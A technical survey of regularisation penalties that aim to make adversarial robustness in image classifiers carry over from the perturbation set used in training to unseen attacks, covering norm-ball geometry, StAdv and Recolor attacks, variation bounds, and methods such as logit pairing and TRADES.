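# Regularisers that improve transfer of adversarial robustness across perturbation sets

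## Why robustness to one set of perturbations fails on another

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a frog after every pixel has changed by an amount too small to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, includes such inputs in the training data. It works fairly well against the kind of alteration used in training, but often badly against other kinds. Some research tries to narrow this gap by adding a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training loss. Almost all of this research concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

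### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. The perturbation set of an input x, written S(x), contains x and every altered version of it that the attacker may use. Many papers call this set a threat model. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a distance ε of x. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in the image, the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the common radii for CIFAR-10 are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

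Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, θ its weights, y the correct label and L the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the version of x with the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing θ to make that loss as low as possible.

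Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at x or a random point nearby, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the perturbation set, PGD projects the result back to the nearest point inside. Training typically repeats this process about ten times. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) describe how the norm changes the step in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. For an ℓ∞ ball, each value moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the projection clips every change to between −ε and ε. For an ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The trainer then updates the weights on the point PGD found, as if it were an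 ordinary training image.

There is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the highest loss that any gradient-based method could find. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

The inner maximum of the min-max objective ranges only over S(x), so a low training loss constrains the model at points inside S(x) but not elsewhere. Here, the source is the perturbation set used in training, and the target is the one used in testing. Robustness carries over automatically if the target lies inside the source (a smaller ball of the same norm, for instance), but the objective does not guarantee it otherwise.

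An unseen attack is one whose perturbation set was not used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, add the condition that the attack must not change what a human would say the image shows. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, use a narrower definition in which the target perturbation set, used at test time, strictly contains the source set, used in training. Most pairs of perturbation sets are not nested in this way, but one can always take their union as the target.

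The experiments report clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, along with robust and union accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a list. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the individual robust accuracies, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

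### The geometry of the norm balls

A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. In that many dimensions, the three balls have very different shapes. For each ball, the table gives the largest size, in each norm, of a change that stays inside it.

| Ball | Largest ℓ1 size | Largest ℓ2 size | Largest ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
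| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

None of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls contains another. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ ball allows moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is roughly 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker limited to that ℓ2 radius can instead change a single colour value of one pixel by 0.5, about 16 times more than the ℓ∞ ball allows. An ℓ1 radius of 12 permits even larger changes to individual values, since an attacker can push twelve of them all the way from black to white and leave the other 3,060 unchanged.

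Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks and measured a robust accuracy of 48.1% against ℓ∞, 59.8% against ℓ2 and 7.7% against ℓ1. Union accuracy over the three was also 7.7%. Training had made the network robust to many tiny pixel changes but not to a few large ones. Some robustness carried over to ℓ2, although training directly on ℓ2 attacks gives more.

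Transfer depends on the shape of the model's function as well as the overlap between the sets. Croce and Hein ask how much ℓ2 robustness follows from robustness to both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ ball. For an arbitrary classifier, the guaranteed radius is at most 0.22, the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two, which is well short of 0.5. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if both balls lie on the correct side, everything in between them (their convex hull) must lie there too, as Croce and Hein's earlier paper, *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), shows. Their formula for the hull gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.61, nearly three times as large, without any training on ℓ2 attacks. They conjecture that deep networks, which are piecewise linear, behave approximately this way.

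### Two attacks that norm balls do not describe

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that moves pixels rather than changing their colours. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced location in the original, interpolated from the four nearest pixels if the location falls between them. The attacker adjusts the displacements to fool the classifier, while penalising differences between neighbouring displacements so that the image bends smoothly.

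Small spatial changes to an image can be large when measured by a norm. If a CIFAR image has a vertical black-to-white edge running its full height, shifting the image sideways by one pixel switches 96 values between black and white. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8, about twenty times the usual radius. Even a shift of a tenth of a pixel has an ℓ2 distance of 0.98 and falls outside both the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. People barely notice such changes. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 participants original images next to their StAdv versions and asked which looked more realistic. Participants picked the altered image 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

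Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced Recolor, which they call ReColorAdv, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. It applies one smooth function to every colour in the image, so all pixels of the same red become the same slightly different red. Because the change is uniform, it preserves shapes and shading, and the attacker can shift colours further before anyone notices. Laidlaw and Feizi allow each RGB channel to move by 0.1, about 25/255, compared with the usual 8/255. Their main version works in CIELUV, a colour space built to match human perception, with a bound of 0.06. A uniform shift of 0.1 across a CIFAR image has an ℓ2 norm of 5.5.

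A norm ball wide enough to contain these images would also contain images with independent noise of the same size on every pixel, because the ball limits only the size of a perturbation, not its direction. Large enough noise makes the picture unreadable. A model cannot learn to classify such images correctly, and it does not need to. StAdv and Recolor perturbations are hard to see because they change pixels in a coordinated way, which a norm does not measure.

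### How badly robustness carries over

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. Its accuracy was 91.17% on clean images and 69.7% under the attacks used in training, but 2.08% under StAdv, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy was higher under ℓ∞ (28.41%) and Recolor (44.94%) attacks, but union accuracy over all four attacks was 1.24%.

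Laidlaw and Feizi trained a small CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time, tested it on all of them, and found that robustness transferred unevenly between attacks.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Recolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.8 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 50.6 |
| StAdv | 82.7 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 8.0 |
| Recolor | 88.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 45.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ protected the network against Recolor slightly better than training on Recolor did, but the Recolor-trained network scored only 5.7% on ℓ∞. This is probably because an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel independently and a Recolor attacker cannot. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that ℓ∞ and Recolor share some robustness because both change pixels in place, whereas StAdv moves content from one pixel to another. Laidlaw and Feizi also found that applying all three attacks to the same image does more damage than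 picking the best of them, so even good union accuracy does not guarantee robustness to the combined attack.

Later results are similar. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on ℓ1 attacks, or on Gabor attacks (which overlay a textured noise), helped against several other attack families, while training on attacks that work through JPEG compression hurt. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD with MalGuise, an attack that rewrites a malicious program while preserving its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

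Training on larger perturbations from the source set can reduce robustness to other attacks. Kang and colleagues trained models on ℓ∞ balls of increasing radius, using 100 ImageNet classes, and scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack. Increasing the radius from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the score on ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score on six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

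Some of this failure may also be unavoidable, whatever the training method. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyse a toy task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak, noisy features are each shifted towards the label by a tiny amount η. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label but can barely change the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but this uses the whole budget and leaves the weak ones unchanged. In an example of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack and an example of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak ones are shifted towards −1. The two examples have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong, and its error averaged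 over the two attacks is at least one half. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ attacks paired with small rotations and translations.

Tramèr and Boneh say that the conflict between types of robustness is milder on real images than in the toy task. When they trained CIFAR-10 models on two kinds of attack at once, error was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for a specialised model. That conflict is real, but it is far too small to explain a fall from 69.7% to 2.08%, so most of that fall looks avoidable.

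### Three goals, and the idea of a penalty

Researchers pursue three different goals here, and a method that suits one may not suit the others.

The most direct approach is to resist several known attacks at once. Because the trainer knows all the perturbation sets, they can replace S(x) in the min-max problem with the union of those sets. Maini and colleagues do this for the three norm balls and reach a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10. The main difficulties are the extra computation and the trade-offs between robustness to different attacks.

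Resisting unseen attacks is harder because the trainer has only the source perturbation set to work with. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) calls this setting partial knowledge, meaning that the attacker may use sets the trainer doesn't know about as well as those it does. The paper tested 16 published defences on a broad collection of attacks, and each defence did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most.

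Results like that led Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, to argue for a third goal, adapting quickly to new attacks. A deployed model should have some resistance to an attack when it is discovered, and an update should soon bring it up to full strength without undoing its defences against older attacks. *Position* defines this goal formally with two limits on the model's error, a loose one for when a new attack appears and a strict one that the updated model must meet within a short time. Dai and colleagues (2025) adopt this framework and propose the first defence designed for it.

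Each regulariser adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss. The penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, grows with the distance between the model's outputs (or its internal features) at different points of the same input's source set. Dai and colleagues proposed variation regularisation (VR) in 2022 and adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) in 2025. Both rely on the hypothesis that if the outputs hardly change across the perturbations used in training, they may also change less under perturbations not used in training.

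## Why limiting output movement should help against unseen attacks

If a perturbation barely moves a classifier's outputs, it barely changes the loss, so limiting how far the outputs can move also limits how much worse one attack can be than another. Dai and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of this kind for a target set that contains the source set, and Dai and colleagues (2025) proved one for any two attacks. Both bounds include the movement caused by the unseen attack, which the trainer cannot measure. Penalising movement on the source alone therefore helps only if it also reduces movement on the target. It does so for linear models, but for neural networks the only evidence is measurements, some of which look unreliable.

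### Variation and the first bound

The 2022 bound splits the classifier into two parts, f = g ∘ h. The feature extractor h turns an image into a list of numbers, and g turns those numbers into logits, the class scores that become probabilities. In most of the paper's experiments h is the entire network, so its outputs are the logits and g changes nothing. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

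$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2$$

This quantity is the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image in N(x), averaged over images. It does not use the label y.

Let R_N(f) be the robust loss over N, meaning the highest loss within N(x), averaged over examples. We want to bound R_T − R_S, the extra loss when the attacker switches from the source S to a larger target T.

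The proof assumes that the loss is K-Lipschitz in the logits and that g is G-Lipschitz in the features. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, K is √2, because its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the length of that difference is at most √2.

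When T contains S, the theorem states that R_T − R_S ≤ KG·V(h,T). The proof is short:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T-R_S &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u\in T(x)}L(f(u),y)-\max_{v\in S(x)}L(f(v),y)\Big]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\big[L(f(u),y)-L(f(v),y)\big]\\
&\le K\;\mathbb{E}\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2\\
&\le KG\;\mathbb{E}\max_{u\in T(x),\,v\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\\
&\le KG\;\mathbb{E}\max_{u,v\in T(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2 = KG\,V(h,T)
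\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the first line subtracts the highest loss in S(x), so subtracting the loss at any other source point leaves at least as much. The next two apply the Lipschitz constants of the loss and of g. The last holds because S lies inside T, so letting v range over all of T cannot lower the maximum. The published theorem is probabilistic because training on a random sample gives a random network. If V(h,T) stays below some level with probability 1 − δ, the gap stays below KG times that level with at least the same probability.

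The bound is wasteful. If S and T are the same set, the true gap is zero, but the bound is still KG·V(h,S). Dai and colleagues remove this slack by comparing the worst target point with the source point nearest to it in feature space, rather than the farthest:

$$R_T-R_S\;\le\; KG\;\mathbb{E}\max_{u\in T(x)}\;\min_{v\in S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2$$

The max-min expression is the directed Hausdorff distance from T(x) to S(x), which is how far the farthest target point is from the source set. It is zero when the two sets coincide. Unlike the right-hand side of the variation bound, it also depends on S, so it can measure how hard a target is for a model trained on a particular source set.

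### From source variation to target variation

A trainer who does not know T can compute V(h,S), but not V(h,T) or the Hausdorff distance. Dai and colleagues connect the two variations using the expansion function from *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021). That paper studies models that train on data from several domains and must then work in others. The expansion function relates how much a feature varies across the training domains to how much it varies across all domains.

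In the adversarial version, an expansion function s from S to T must satisfy three conditions. It increases, with s(z) ≥ z; it tends to zero as z does, with s(0) = 0; and V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor h in the class under consideration. If such a function exists, the theorem gives

$$R_T-R_S\;\le\; KG\;s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

Because s is an increasing function, lowering the source variation lowers the bound, even if the trainer knows neither T nor s. This motivates variation regularisation, which adds source variation to the training loss.

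Sometimes no expansion function exists. If the source contains only the clean image, V(h,S) is zero for every h, because there are no two different points to compare. V(h,T) can still be large, and no function with s(0) = 0 can bound it. The exception is a class containing only constant extractors, for which both variations are zero.

The same problem arises with a larger source set if the network is flexible enough. Such a network could hold its outputs constant inside every source set and change them sharply just outside, making source variation zero and target variation large. The existence of an expansion function is therefore an assumption about the networks that training produces. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether it holds for neural networks.

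### The linear case

A linear extractor h(x) = Wx + b cannot be flat in one place and steep in another. The offset b cancels, leaving h(u) − h(v) = W(u − v). Two points in an ℓp ball of radius ε can differ by any vector of ℓp size up to 2ε, so, ignoring the limits on pixel values,

$$V(h,\text{ball})=2\varepsilon\max_{\|t\|_p\le 1}\|Wt\|_2$$

For p = 2, the maximum is σ_max(W), the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. In any norm, the variation is proportional to the radius, so the expansion function from a ball of radius ε₁ to a ball of radius ε₂ in the same norm is exactly s(z) = (ε₂/ε₁)z.

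Dai and colleagues also prove that a linear expansion function exists from any ℓp ball to the union of that ball with any ℓq ball, if the condition number σ_max(W)/σ_min(W) stays below a fixed limit B. The function's slope is proportional to B, so the function becomes useless when W stretches some directions far more than others.

The condition turns out to be unnecessary, because every ℓp ball contains an ℓ2 ball. Let r be the radius of an ℓ2 ball around x that fits inside S(x), and let R be the radius of one that contains T(x). Then

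$$V(h,S)\ge 2r\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$$
$$V(h,T)\le 2R\,\sigma_{\max}(W)\le \tfrac{R}{r}\,V(h,S)$$

so s(z) = (R/r)z works for every W. Take CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 source of radius 0.5 and a target that adds the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Here r is 0.5 and R is 1.74, which gives a slope of 3.5. With the ℓ∞ ball as the source and the same target, r is only 8/255 and the slope is about 55. Both are upper limits, and a particular W may do much better.

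When h has a single output, W is one row of weights w, and the variation is 2ε‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 source and 2ε‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ source. Penalising variation is then the same as penalising the size of the weights, in a norm that depends on the source. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of norm in regularised adversarial training for binary classification matters more as perturbations grow, at least when data are scarce.

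Dai and colleagues tested the linear theory on artificial data. They drew 1,000 points per class from two round Gaussian clouds in 25 or 100 dimensions, with centres that differ only in the first coordinate (0.25 for one class and 0.75 for the other). They measured the variation of 100 random linear extractors, using a source radius of 0.01 and a target radius of 0.05. When source and target used the same norm, the fitted slopes were between 4.87 and 5.02, compared with an exact value of 5. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the slope was about 21 in 25 dimensions and 39 in 100, below the R/r limits of 25 and 50.

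They also trained linear classifiers on these data with and without the penalty. The penalty narrowed the gap between target and source loss across the radii they tried, but reduced accuracy somewhat at small radii. Most of these measurements used the training points, since the theory concerns a change of attack, not of data. In one setting they repeated the test on 2,000 new points and saw the same trend.

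### Measured slopes and predicted losses

For neural networks, Dai and colleagues looked for an expansion function by experiment. They trained ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, and saved each network every ten epochs and at its best epoch. This gave 315 snapshots for each source. They measured every snapshot's source and target variation on the logits and plotted one against the other. The fitted expansion function is the shallowest line through the origin that lies on or above all the points.

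Putting the slope into the theorem gives a prediction of the target loss. One network trained on ℓ∞ attacks without the penalty had a source loss of 0.93 and a source variation of 4.90. The slope from radius 8/255 to 16/255 was 1.72, so the predicted target loss was 0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 = 12.85. The measured loss was 2.44. A network trained with the penalty had a source loss of 1.26 and a variation of 0.98. The same slope gives a predicted target loss of 3.64, and the measured loss was 1.76.

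The table gives results for all six source-target pairs. The ℓ∞ source has radius 8/255, the ℓ2 source has radius 0.5, and StAdv, which shifts pixels, has a bound of 0.05.

| Source and target | Slope | Predicted, no penalty | True, no penalty | Predicted, penalty | True, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ to ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞ to ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
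| ℓ∞ to StAdv | 1.29 | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2 to ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2 to ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| ℓ2 to StAdv | 14.32 | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

Most predictions are far too high, and they don't rank the attacks well. For the unpenalised ℓ2 network, the ℓ∞ attack has a higher predicted loss than StAdv, but StAdv's true loss is more than four times as high. Part of the problem is that the predictions follow a straight line, while target variation grows more slowly than the line as source variation increases. The predictions are therefore worst for networks with high variation. Dai and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic curve might fit better.

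As predicted, the penalty lowered the true target loss in five of the six pairs. The exception was the move from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, where the unpenalised network had no gap between source and target loss for the penalty to close. There, the penalty raised the source loss from 0.93 to 1.26, and the target loss rose with it.

In the row for ℓ2 attacks of radius 1, the true loss exceeds the prediction for both networks (1.93 against 1.91, and 1.51 against 1.16), so the fitted estimate is not a guaranteed bound. The theorem must hold here, so the fitted slope must be too low. With a source loss of 0.85, the penalised network's target loss of 1.51 implies a target variation of at least (1.51 − 0.85)/√2, or 0.47. That is 2.3 times its source variation of 0.20, while the fitted slope allows only 1.14 times. For a linear extractor, the target variation would be exactly twice the source variation.

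The most likely cause is the search for the two farthest points. It uses PGD, which can miss the true maximum, so any measured variation is a lower bound, and the search seems to have stopped well short of the maximum in the larger ℓ2 ball. The same fault in the smaller ball would explain why the slope from the ℓ2 source to the ℓ∞ target is 16.12, well above 3.5, the most that any linear extractor could produce. 300 randomly initialised ResNet-18s also gave a high slope, 13.43, so the result is probably not just due to training flattening the networks inside the ℓ2 ball and leaving them steep outside it. I would not rely much on the exact value of any slope that involves an ℓ2 ball.

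A straight line fits poorly when StAdv is the source. Using 60 networks trained with a StAdv bound of 0.03, Dai and colleagues fitted slopes of 28.61 for the ℓ∞ ball, 3.64 for the ℓ2 ball and 2.80 for StAdv with a bound of 0.05. Target variation rose steeply while source variation was near zero, then levelled off. They suggest a function made of two straight pieces. If that is the right shape, a moderate penalty on a StAdv source would help little against the other attacks, because target variation falls mostly once source variation is already close to zero.

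### A bound for any two attacks

To apply the 2022 theorem to an ℓ2 source and StAdv images, one must take the union of the two sets as the target. The theorem in Dai and colleagues (2025) needs no such step, because it measures all movement from the clean image. For an attack with perturbation set C, let

$$d_C(x)=\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$$

This is the farthest the attack can move the logits of x. For any two sets C₁ and C₂, and n randomly drawn images, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

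$$R_{C_1}-R_{C_2}\;\le\;\frac{K}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[d_{C_1}(x_i)+d_{C_2}(x_i)\Big]+D$$

The proof starts with the highest-loss points, x′ in C₁(x) and x″ in C₂(x). Their losses differ by at most K‖f(x′) − f(x″)‖₂. By the triangle inequality, the distance between f(x′) and f(x″) is at most their distances from f(x), the logits of the clean image, added together. Those distances are at most d_{C₁}(x) and d_{C₂}(x) respectively. Averaging over the n images gives the sum, and D covers the difference between this sample and the whole distribution.

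The published value of D is M√(log(2/δ)/2n), where M is an upper limit on the loss. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. Because the difference between two losses can range from −M to M, the inequality actually gives twice the published value. The doubled value is only 0.027 with M = 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence. The inequality also requires the network to be fixed before the images are drawn, so the average should be taken over test images, not the training set.

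The theorem requires the loss to be both bounded and Lipschitz. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general. Dai and colleagues point out that the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, is bounded, but it jumps at the decision boundary and so is not Lipschitz. For any one network, cross-entropy meets both conditions because pixel values are bounded and a continuous network's logits are therefore bounded too, though the bound on the loss, M, may be large.

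A corollary gives the same upper bound on the gap between the loss on clean images and the union loss, where the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks for each image. The proof compares the worst altered image directly with the clean one, so the bound could use the larger of the two distances instead of their sum.

The bound supports using penalties against known attacks because the trainer can reduce both distances. For an unseen attack, the trainer can reduce only the source attack's distance. The other distance remains in the bound, and the theorem does not guarantee that it shrinks. Dai and colleagues infer that penalising one attack should help against others, but this depends on some link between the two movements, as the 2022 argument using the expansion function did.

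The theorem adapts a bound by Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, on the gap between clean and adversarial loss for a single attack. They measured movement in the features before the last linear layer and multiplied it by a norm of that layer's weights. Dai and colleagues prove a feature version of their own theorem with the same factor. The factor matters because a network can shrink its features tenfold, enlarge the final weights tenfold, and compute the same function. Low variation in the features therefore guarantees a small loss gap only if the final weights are also small.

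These bounds are loose too. Nern and colleagues took two robustly pretrained networks, trained a new final layer for each of three image tasks, and compared the bound with the measured gap. Across the six combinations, the bound was about 12 to 55 times too large.

### Why a small gap is not a low loss

Both theorems limit a difference between losses, and that difference can be small even for a bad classifier. A model that ignores the image and gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has zero variation under every attack. Its accuracy is 10%, and its loss is always ln 10, or about 2.30, which is lower than the 2.44 of the unpenalised ℓ∞ network at radius 16/255. The adversarial loss in the training objective has to keep the network from reaching this solution, and it will fail if the penalty is too strong.

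Variation also depends on the scale of the logits, so halving every logit halves the variation without changing any prediction. Accuracy depends on how far the logits move relative to the margin, which is the top class's lead over its nearest rival. Nern and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for features. For logits, the prediction cannot change if they move by less than the margin divided by √2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments many images stayed correctly classified without meeting it.

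In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, the gap between union and clean loss widened even when both losses fell. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks and trained it for 25 more epochs to resist StAdv as well. They compared runs with no penalty, with a penalty on random noise, and with adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises d_C(x). In every run, the gap rose and fell with the distance the attacks moved the logits, as the corollary suggests, and both the gap and the distance were much smaller with a penalty. The gap still widened over time in all three runs. With a penalty, both losses fell, but the clean loss fell faster. Without one, the clean loss fell while the union loss rose.

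## The penalties and what each one compares

Since 2018, researchers have proposed penalties on the distance between a network's outputs at two versions of the same image. The penalties differ in which two versions they compare, whether those versions are chosen by an optimiser or at random, how they measure distance, and at which layer of the network they measure it. In the formulas below, r(x) is the penalty for one image x, before averaging over the training images; f(x) is the network's vector of logits for x; p(x) is the resulting vector of class probabilities; and S(x) is the source perturbation set.

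### Logit pairing and TRADES

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a clean image and its adversarial version the same label. As Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, pointed out, nothing in the loss indicates that these two images are more alike than any other two images of that class. They added a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

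$$r_{\text{pair}}(x)=\|f(x)-f(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2,\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

The penalty uses the adversarial image that PGD has already generated for training, so it requires no separate search. The rest of the loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus the adversarial loss.

As a control, Kannan and colleagues paired the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes, and trained without any adversarial images. To their surprise, this gave high measured robustness on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They suspected that the network had learned to produce smaller logits. Penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, worked better than clean pairing on MNIST. Any penalty on logit distance can also shrink the logits. Adversarial logit pairing had its most impressive results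 on ImageNet, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) cut the defended network's accuracy to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, drops the adversarial loss and relies on the penalty alone for robustness. The reasoning starts from two ways a classifier can fail under attack. It may get the clean image wrong, or it may get the clean image right but have a decision boundary close enough for the attacker to cross. TRADES has one term for each:

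$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The strength β corresponds to 1/λ in the original notation. With β close to zero, TRADES is ordinary training on clean images. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments on a ResNet-18, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

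Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a general loss, such as cross-entropy, between the two predictions. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as a KL divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The choice between cross-entropy and KL makes no difference to the search for x′, because

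$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x')=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+H(p(x))$$

and the entropy H(p(x)) does not depend on x′. It does depend on the network's weights, however, so training with cross-entropy also pushes clean predictions towards higher confidence.

### Random corners and attacked augmentations

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, used no attacks in training at all. They drew a random vector ρ whose entries are all +ε or −ε, which makes x + ρ and x − ρ opposite corners of the ℓ∞ ball, and penalised the squared distance between the outputs there:

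$$r_{\text{corner}}(x)=\|f(x+\rho)-f(x-\rho)\|_2^2$$

The idea comes from manifold regularisation, an older technique that keeps a function's gradient small where data are likely to occur. If the gradient of f is never larger than δ/ε within distance ε of x, the output there cannot differ from f(x) by more than δ.

A second term works inside the network. A ReLU network is built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so each image produces a pattern of units that are on and off. The number of units that differ between two images is the Hamming distance between their patterns. It changes in jumps, which makes it useless for gradient descent, so Jin and Rinard replaced it with a smooth version. If a unit's inputs are a at one corner and b at the other, its contribution is

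$$|\tanh(\alpha a)-\tanh(\alpha b)|,\qquad \alpha=8$$

Using both terms gave much higher robust accuracy than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with both scored 69.95% on clean images and 40.54% under an ℓ∞ PGD attack. The output term alone gave 34.74% and 20.11%, and the Hamming term alone gave 90.24% and 24.87%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, the full method scored 36.90% for ℓ∞ and 57.53% for ℓ2. Training took 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training. Adversarial training was still more robust to the attack it trained on, scoring 45.8% under PGD.

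Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, were mainly trying to stop robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. They take two random augmentations of an image, T₁(x) and T₂(x), made by operations such as cropping, flipping and blanking out a patch. PGD then attacks each one separately, giving perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ that maximise the loss. The penalty compares the predictions on the two attacked images:

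$$r_{\text{aug}}(x)=\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\tau(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,p_\tau(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

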